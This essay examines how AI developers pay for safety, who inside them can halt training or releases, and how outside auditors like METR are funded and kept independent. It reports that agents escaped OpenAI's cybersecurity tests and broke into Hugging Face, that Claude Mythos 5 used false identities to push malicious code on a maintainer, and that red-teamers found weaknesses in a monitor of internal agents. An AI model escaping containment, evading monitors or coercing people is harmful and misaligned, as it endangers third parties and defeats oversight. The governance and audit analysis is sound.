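Some employees have concluded that the pressure is already too strong. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, responded that he personally put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the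 writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Coxon and Robinson had inside knowledge of the companies and gave up well-paid work, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss. But people who leave are likely to be more worried than those who stay, and those who stay often own shares that would lose value if the company slowed down, so we can't tell from the disagreement between the two groups how much more a developer should spend.

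Many employees who stayed have asked for common rules. In July 2026, 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

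Companies racing each other have good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. In the two-company example, each would pay up to $1 billion a year for a rule that kept both careful. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such requests need not be "acts of public-minded restraint", because common limits relieve companies of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics suspect that established companies instead want regulation to protect them from new competitors. Executives give up very little by voicing support, so their statements are consistent with either motive.

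Then, on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, each developer therefore has as much to gain from going faster as it did before.

### When safety pays for itself

The result can reverse if customers prefer the careful company, rather than leaving it as the argument so far has assumed. Suppose that in the two-company example, the careful company takes $0.6 billion of profit from a careless rival instead of losing $1 billion to it. If B stays careful, A earns $8 billion by staying careful and $7.9 billion by cutting. If B cuts, A earns $7.1 billion by staying careful and $7 billion by cutting. Both companies therefore choose caution without a penalty or an agreement.

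Some customers seem willing to pay for caution. Anthropic charged its partners a high price for the restricted Mythos model, though they were paying for its abilities too. Jensen and colleagues suggest the safety tax may disappear for self-driving cars, because hardly anyone would buy a car that drove well but crashed often. A business that lets an AI agent handle its payments or edit its software has similar reasons to want one that follows instructions and reports its mistakes. SAN suggests that a high valuation for Anthropic would show that investors also see safety as an advantage.

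Accidents are also expensive for the company that causes them. The attack on Hugging Face interrupted some of OpenAI's training for weeks and led California to sue OpenAI. A company that expects such losses has a selfish reason to prevent accidents. Akshay Krishnaswamy, the chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people can work out how to scale up AI models safely, in part through open models.

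Safety methods can also improve the product, as training a model to follow instructions does. A tool for finding out why a model deceives its users may also help engineers fix ordinary errors.

Customers can reward a developer only for the safety improvements they notice. If an agent deletes files once in a thousand tasks, a large customer will find out within days and may switch to a competitor. The same customer cannot tell whether the developer has reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Customers also notice when a safeguard blocks legitimate work, and their complaints push developers to loosen it.

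A developer can spend heavily on reliability and still neglect rare disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier developers do this. They keep investing in data and computing power because these reliably produce better models, while research into unlikely but catastrophic failures has no such dependable return. The paper's evidence includes a growing number of reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports are anecdotal, but one would expect the market to fail here because customers cannot see how carefully a developer tested its model.

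## Who inside a company enforces the rules?

Enforcement depends first on people inside the company, because they can see how carefully it tests its models. At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety staff run the tests and give advice, but senior executives decide whether to keep training a model and whether to release it. Each company's board can overrule its executives, but directors depend on them for much of their information. Employing people to check these decisions would cost a large developer tens of millions of dollars a year, and letting them delay a product could cost it hundreds of millions.

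### The three lines

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The people whose work creates a risk must control it. A separate group sets limits for them and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board, not to the managers they examine.

At an AI developer, the research and product teams take the risks. Evaluation, security and compliance staff oversee those teams, usually under an executive who signs off on the remaining risk. An auditor might review the files on the last ten releases to see how often the company approved a model before the tests had finished.

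| Group | People it needs | Access it needs | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Engineers with time set aside for safeguards | Their own models, logs and test results | To stop their own work at once |
| Overseers | Specialists good enough to have built the model | The same models and logs, without asking the builders | To block a run or release unless a named executive overrules them in writing |
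| Auditors | Investigators with no part in the decision | Records of all decisions, including rejected advice | To report to the board without a manager's approval |

Suppose a developer employs 30 specialists to judge test results and safeguards, at $1 million each, and 15 auditors at $600,000 each. Together they cost $39 million a year, less than 2% of the middle safety budget of $2.19 billion. But if they delay a model by a month, the company loses about $310 million in sales, even on the lower of the earlier estimates. An executive who wants to save money can therefore gain much more by overruling these people than by dismissing them.

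Few developers describe such an arrangement in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on whether they described an executive in charge of risk, and the median score was zero. Only Anthropic, at 75%, described the position in detail. Seven companies also scored zero for internal audit. The scores reflect only what the frameworks say, so a company could have an excellent audit team and still score zero.

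Governance is also where companies could most easily improve. A company that copied the best practice of each of its competitors would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%. The gap is smaller in the three other areas the paper covers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because other industries have already worked out how to govern risk, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still being developed. That seems right, since a developer can set up an audit department without any scientific breakthrough.

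A company's risk officer may also help build its models. Anthropic calls its risk officer the responsible scaling officer, and in October 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, who was already its chief science officer. He understood the models and had the standing to be heard, but he was also judging the dangers of research he helped to lead.

### Who can halt training or a release

OpenAI has published the most explicit chain of command. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. They can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". If the group concludes that a model's safeguards are too weak, the chief executive can still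 release the model unless the board steps in.

An argument for this arrangement is that one person is clearly accountable and can act fast in an emergency. But an adviser who keeps objecting to releases may not get a second term. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override the group.

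The table compares OpenAI with its two closest rivals. The entry on who may halt work at Anthropic describes the company's 2025 framework, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may halt training or release? | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, deciding together | The chief executive or a delegate; the board's safety committee can also halt a release | Senior executives; whether anyone else can is unclear |
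| To whom do they report? | The board, most of whose members a trust elects | The company's board; a nonprofit foundation controls the company | The chief executive of Alphabet, its parent company |
| Does the company publish the decision? | It publishes test results and reasoning for major models | It promises results and reasoning for major releases, with sensitive parts removed | It publishes test results in model reports |
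| Who can overrule it? | The board | The board | Alphabet's management and board |

The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. It recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits. Google DeepMind also answers to its parent company, Alphabet, which has other businesses to protect. Alphabet might stop a release that threatened its reputation, or press for one that its other products needed.

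None of the three routinely announces decisions not to train or release something, so outsiders mostly see approvals and can't tell how often safety staff object or how often their objections succeed.

### OpenAI's safety committee

In 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former corporate lawyer. The committee receives briefings on major models and, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company deals with a safety concern.

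The 2025 agreement with California's attorney general made this authority harder for the company to take away. Fortune (2025) reported soon afterwards that the committee could halt a release over concerns ranging from weapons of mass destruction to users' mental health. Kolter would not say whether it had ever done so. The committee may have blocked a dangerous model in private, or it may never have blocked one, either because it didn't need to or because it wasn't willing to.

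The committee's main weakness is probably its limited access to information. The Preparedness Framework promises it "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports from the company's leaders, but its members have to know what to ask for. If a manager's summary leaves out a worrying test result, four outside directors are unlikely to discover it on their own. Ten investigators who worked only for the committee could read the original results, and would cost about $10 million a year at $1 million each.

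In September 2026 the committee gained a member who can judge technical evidence himself. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems aligned with human interests. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he has a seat on its board but attends the company's as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters concerning OpenAI, so his appointment strengthens oversight inside the company but slightly weakens it outside.

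### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The law allows its directors to consider the public but does not make them directly accountable to it, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic did not think this was enough, so it created a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust began with limited power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a plan for five trustees to elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two and eventually three, and to receive advance notice of certain important decisions. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that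 Anthropic had not published the details.

The stock-market filing of October 2026 partly answered this question. The trust can now elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders will jointly hold one share carrying 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Outside investors therefore can't vote out the trust's directors or force the company to speed up.

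The trust cannot itself stop a training run, but its directors are a majority of the board. If they wanted to halt a model and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not, they could order him to stop or replace him. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair, are both founders, so the employees might decide the outcome of a serious dispute. Many of them own shares, which may give them a reason to oppose a halt, though some employees at AI developers have petitioned for a slower pace.

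Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees act mainly by choosing directors, which takes months, while a decision about a dangerous test may have to be made in minutes. The founders' share protects Anthropic from impatient investors, but much less from the founders' own mistakes about a risk.

### What went wrong in July 2026

AI agents escaped from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and broke into the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. No one could have expected a board committee to prevent this, because people much lower in the company made the important decisions.

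According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, security staff opened an investigation, repaired the system and let testing resume. The leaders responsible for that response did not know what the other team had seen. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July, at least seven weeks after the team first noticed the agents' behaviour and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

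The incident also shows that evaluation staff, who normally examine the dangers other teams create, can create dangers themselves. Testing a model's hacking skills is dangerous, and here the models ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI was monitoring many of its training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone outside the evaluation team should therefore approve the precautions for a dangerous test.

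OpenAI responded with clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. It makes sense to let many people stop a run but only a few restart it. If a run uses $300 million of compute a month and a false alarm halts it for six hours, the company wastes at most about $2.5 million. Restarting too early can cost far more, as it did in July.

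People may still be too slow. OpenAI wants software to eventually shut down the most serious cases by itself, and in November 2026 it introduced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page. Someone must still decide how suspicious an agent's behaviour has to be before the software acts. If the research team sets that threshold, it can leave the automatic shutdown switched on but set the threshold so high that the software almost never acts.

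### When companies did stop

OpenAI has halted work at least three times since the middle of 2026, and each halt affected a different part of the business.

In the smallest case, a limited group of employees was using a model for long tasks when it failed in ways that the tests before its internal release had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended access, built new tests and monitoring from the failures, and then let some employees use the model again. OpenAI has since added an alignment test that Astra and similar models must pass before employees can use them. The Future of Life Institute had recommended in July that OpenAI evaluate such risks before wide internal use instead of afterwards.

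After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also restricted access to the research model mainly responsible, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had deactivated it. OpenAI had never intended to sell the model, so it lost no sales by giving it up.

The third halt, at OpenAI, was the expensive one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was pausing some work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI confirmed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Engineers reviewed the suspended work item by item and moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. OpenAI restarted its largest run in late August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

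These halts show that a leading developer can stop valuable work without a court order, but they are weaker evidence that its safety staff can make it stop. When OpenAI announced the August measures, it did not say who had ordered them or mention any role for the advisory group or the board's committee. The chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly defended the decision, which came just after an embarrassing incident at the company. Stronger evidence would be a halt that safety staff demanded and the chief executive opposed, before anything had gone wrong.

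Outsiders can't be sure how OpenAI organises its overseers. The Financial Times reported in August that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A reorganisation need not weaken the work, but an audit would have to establish who now does each of the team's jobs and whether those people report to someone whose main task is to ship products.

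### How staff can report a breach

Employees are often the only people who can tell that a company has broken its own rules. Under the Preparedness Framework, any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation through the company's policy for raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to investigate. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, unless the material is highly sensitive. They need to know what the group recommended before they can report that the company ignored it.

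Employees also have to be able to report a violation to someone other than the person they are accusing. Anthropic's 2025 framework let staff report violations anonymously to the responsible scaling officer and take complaints about that officer to the board. OpenAI's employees might need a similar option if they believed the chief executive had misled the board's committee.

Written policies don't help much if employees fear the consequences of using them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of Meta. They found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

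A whistleblowing channel might not have prevented the July incident. The team that saw the warning signs in May was not necessarily accusing anyone of misconduct, and may not have realised how serious the signs were. A company needs a simpler rule for such cases, for example that teams report every unexplained escape from a test environment within a day to one named person, who can compare reports across teams.

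### Grading the companies

Outsiders have tried to grade companies on these practices. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents and survey answers about nine companies and sorted them under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts in AI and its governance graded the companies from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

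| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Three of the governance grade's four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's structure and mandate, so the grade reveals less about who can halt a model than its name suggests. The institute covers decision-making in its safety frameworks category, which it divides into the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues use. Anthropic leads in both assessments, but they examine similar documents in similar ways, so the second result adds less support than an independent one would.

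Some indicators also measure cooperation with the institute or agreement with its views. A company gets credit for answering the institute's survey, which four of the nine did not do, and for endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. These objections probably don't explain the large gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but they may explain the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which scored 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale that runs to 4.3.

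The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of OpenAI's broad range of tests. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, an OpenAI team had already seen agents escaping their restrictions. The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in took place about a month later.

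## What can outside auditors check, and who should pay them?

Outside auditors with access to a developer's models, records and staff can check whether the developer ran the tests, installed the safeguards and followed the decision rules it promised. They cannot yet rule out that the company is deceiving them. An audit costs between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million dollars a year, so auditing a dozen frontier developers would probably cost less than $100 million a year in fees. Keeping the auditors independent of the companies and finding enough qualified people is harder than paying for the audits.

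An auditor who read OpenAI's internal incident reports in June might have learned that its agents were escaping their restrictions. The Future of Life Institute could not learn this from public documents and survey answers. The auditor could have found it only if someone had recorded the problem and OpenAI had shared the report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has founded a nonprofit, AVERI, to promote such audits. AVERI does not plan to conduct any itself (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

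### How an audit works

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before its release. An auditor hired only to check whether OpenAI's public models refused dangerous requests would have missed the July incident, in which the agents ran with reduced safeguards inside a test.

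An auditor needs access to models, records and people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has negotiated such access with several developers. For the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its risk report both with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. A company can protect its most sensitive material by showing it to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

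Next, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and adds others, which can be cheap. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Even at $1 million a year per person, the labour would have cost about $60,000 at Anthropic and $120,000 at OpenAI.

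The auditor writes up the findings, and the company can then correct factual errors. Companies can use this stage to soften a conclusion, so it helps if the auditor discloses what changed. The full report can go to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a version without confidential information.

After an audit, someone has to check that the company fixed what the auditor found. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but that METR had not verified this. A finding can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions on which it depends, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

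### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests a particular system with limited access, relying heavily on the company's information | How that system performed in those tests | Whether the rest of the company works safely |
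| AAL-2 | Sees more internal information, relies less on the company's statements and examines company-wide risks | Whether the company's practices match its claims, if its records are genuine | Whether the company has withheld or altered records |
| AAL-3 | Verifies more claims directly and takes few assumptions for granted | Whether there are serious errors that a lighter audit would miss | Whether a determined company has hidden something |
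| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, with methods that resist deception | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Whether the standard itself is strict enough |

AAL-1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Kahn calls assurance at the top level "treaty grade", meaning governments could rely on it in an international agreement.

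An example shows why the upper levels are much harder. Suppose a developer made 200 decisions in a year about starting, continuing or releasing models, and broke its own rules in five of them. An auditor who reads 40 files chosen at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one violation, and one who reads 100 has a 97% chance. But if the company chooses the files, or removes the five that record violations from the archive, reading more files won't help. The auditor would have to compare the archive with evidence that the company cannot easily alter, such as independent records of when its chips were running.

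Even a perfect audit would only check whether a company meets some standard. A developer that promises to pause "as appropriate" could pass at AAL-4 without ever pausing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the discussion of auditing is further along than the science. Companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove true or false. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on a benchmark only because it learned in training to game the test.

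Outside auditors can check whether a developer followed its safety procedures more easily than they can judge whether its model is safe. With existing methods, an auditor can establish whether OpenAI's staff responded to an alert within 30 minutes, or whether the company released a model before the tests had finished. Judging that a model is safe requires a theory of what could go wrong, and two competent auditors might disagree.

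### What the industry would pay

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit would cost several million dollars a year. The table shows these prices multiplied by twelve, the number of companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues compared, with "several million" counted as $3 million to $8 million.

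| Level | Fee for one developer | Fees for twelve developers |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $0.3–0.6 million per audit | $3.6–7.2 million |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more per audit | $12 million or more |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 | $3–8 million a year | $36–96 million a year |

The estimate in the last row is the least certain, because nobody has carried out such an audit. Automation may lower some of the costs, though Brundage and colleagues expect others to remain. Total spending also depends on the number of audits. If each of the twelve companies released four important models a year and bought a separate AAL-1 audit for each, the industry would pay $14 million to $29 million a year.

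AVERI's budget suggests how much work these fees would buy. Kahn reported that AVERI was seeking $13 million to pay for 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, an AAL-1 fee covers 8 to 16 months of one person's time, and $1 million covers a little over two years. That is enough time to read many files, but not to check everything at a company with thousands of employees.

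The fee is only part of the cost, because the company also has to support the auditors. Suppose 30 employees, who each cost the company $1 million a year, spend a tenth of their time answering questions and finding records. That would cost $3 million, and secure accounts and compute for the auditors' tests might cost another $2 million. With a $1 million fee, the audit would cost $6 million a year, or $72 million across twelve companies. The illustrative middle budget of $2.19 billion for one large developer includes $20 million for outside checks, which would cover the audit and leave $14 million for specialist testers.

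An audit becomes expensive if the company has to wait for it. Even on the lower estimate, delaying a new model by a month costs a large developer about $310 million in sales, some fifty times the $6 million. Auditors can avoid most of this loss by working alongside the developer throughout the year instead of starting when a model is ready for release. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies accept audits, the responsible ones bear costs that their rivals avoid.

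### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most in-depth outside assessment of a frontier developer in 2026 examined only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because Anthropic's safety framework treats a dramatic acceleration as a sign of greater danger. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, Bot Mutiny reported.

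METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clearly defined goals about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Much of the evidence came from an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the company's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

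The work took a little over half a person-year, which would cost about $250,000 at AVERI's rate. METR found something that outsiders could not have learned from Anthropic's publications. In August the company had told the public that AI was greatly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of that report as less definite. The private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

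METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published it five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its definition of dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had already warned investors that this might be imminent, so the timing doesn't prove that METR persuaded the company.

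Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning and have to trust its account of the missing evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which competitors would like to have, but a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

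METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. As a result, no outsider has verified the company's estimate that safety took 6% of its research and development compute. A conventional auditor with an agreed scope could have reported the withdrawal as a limitation on its opinion, and METR in effect did so by disclosing it.

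A lighter review a few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments. Anthropic removed more from the later assessment, which isn't surprising because METR had learned many more of its secrets, so an absence of redactions can mean that the auditor saw little worth hiding.

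### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit can miss a violation that a company commits in February and corrects by November. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had opened discussions with several others.

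*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). These terms are better than those of the lighter review, though November's assessment shows how much a company can remove without a veto.

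Anthropic says the arrangement is a way to be accountable for decisions it can't fully explain in public. Some of the relevant information would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators examine it and publish their conclusions, with their reasons. In a 2025 technical report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, likewise presented outside work as an addition to a developer's own testing. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors choose their own measures and criteria, instead of only confirming the results of tests the company selected.

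The comparison with banks is limited because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to the company and no authority that the company couldn't revoke. This is a fair description of METR's legal position, but it underrates the effect of publication. If Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, customers, employees and regulators would want to know why. The prospect of those questions might deter the company from expelling METR over a serious finding, though probably not from quietly narrowing the scope of the next assessment.

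Government institutes are less dependent on the companies because taxpayers fund their testing. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. However, government institutes still need access, which developers have mostly given voluntarily, and their priorities can change with the government. A White House official told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the top companies needed to agree among themselves on what they wanted.

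Outside testers can also cause accidents. Bot Mutiny reported that during a UK AI Security Institute test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created false identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The institute said it found no evidence of real-world harm. An institute that tests dangerous models needs the same isolated environments and monitoring as the developer, which adds to its costs.

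### When the company chooses its auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can decline to rehire it. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, writing one costs the auditor $2 million on average. Suppose also that a falsely favourable report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and that discovery would cost the auditor $20 million in lost business. The expected penalty is only $1 million, so an auditor that cared only about profit would write the favourable report.

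The result would change if repeat checks raised the chance of discovery to 15%, which would bring the expected penalty to $3 million. It would also change if another body chose and paid the auditor, because a harsh report would no longer put the contract at risk. In that case, even the original 5% chance of discovery would be enough.

Most auditors could please a client without lying outright, by choosing an easier test, accepting a manager's explanation without asking for the logs, or describing a serious problem as an area for improvement. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, in either direction.

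### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on what happens when companies stop choosing their auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat already required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Working with the state's environmental regulator, the economists randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

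The new system assigned auditors to factories at random and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians later repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors.

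Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Better reports could have this effect because the regulator had the power to punish or close factories that broke the rules.

The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. It's weaker evidence about which part of the reform mattered, because it introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat checks together. An AI regulator that copied only the central payment might get much less of the benefit.

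Some audits of AI developers would also be harder to verify than audits of the factories. Two technicians can measure the same chimney and expect similar readings, and the law sets a limit on those readings. Some AI checks come close to this, such as counting how often a model gives in to a fixed set of jailbreaks or how long staff took to answer alerts. A second auditor could repeat these and catch a false report. But if two auditors disagree about whether a model is hiding its intentions, that doesn't show that either was dishonest, so a second audit couldn't be used to decide who earns a bonus for accuracy.

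Random assignment would be harder as well. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many qualified auditors, while only about a dozen frontier developers need auditing and few organisations can audit them. With three qualified auditors, a company would get the same one again a third of the time. Each new auditor would also need months to learn how the company works, and one more organisation would know its secrets. Assigning an auditor for a fixed term of perhaps three years, which the company could not shorten, would preserve much of the independence while requiring fewer new auditors.

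### Who else could pay?

METR avoids the most direct conflict by refusing money from AI companies. METR says it also rejects donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. Its funders include foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small technical contract with the European AI Office. AVERI's rules are looser, and it has accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "would love to see more accountability". That may be true, but some of them probably own shares in companies whose audits AVERI wants to shape.

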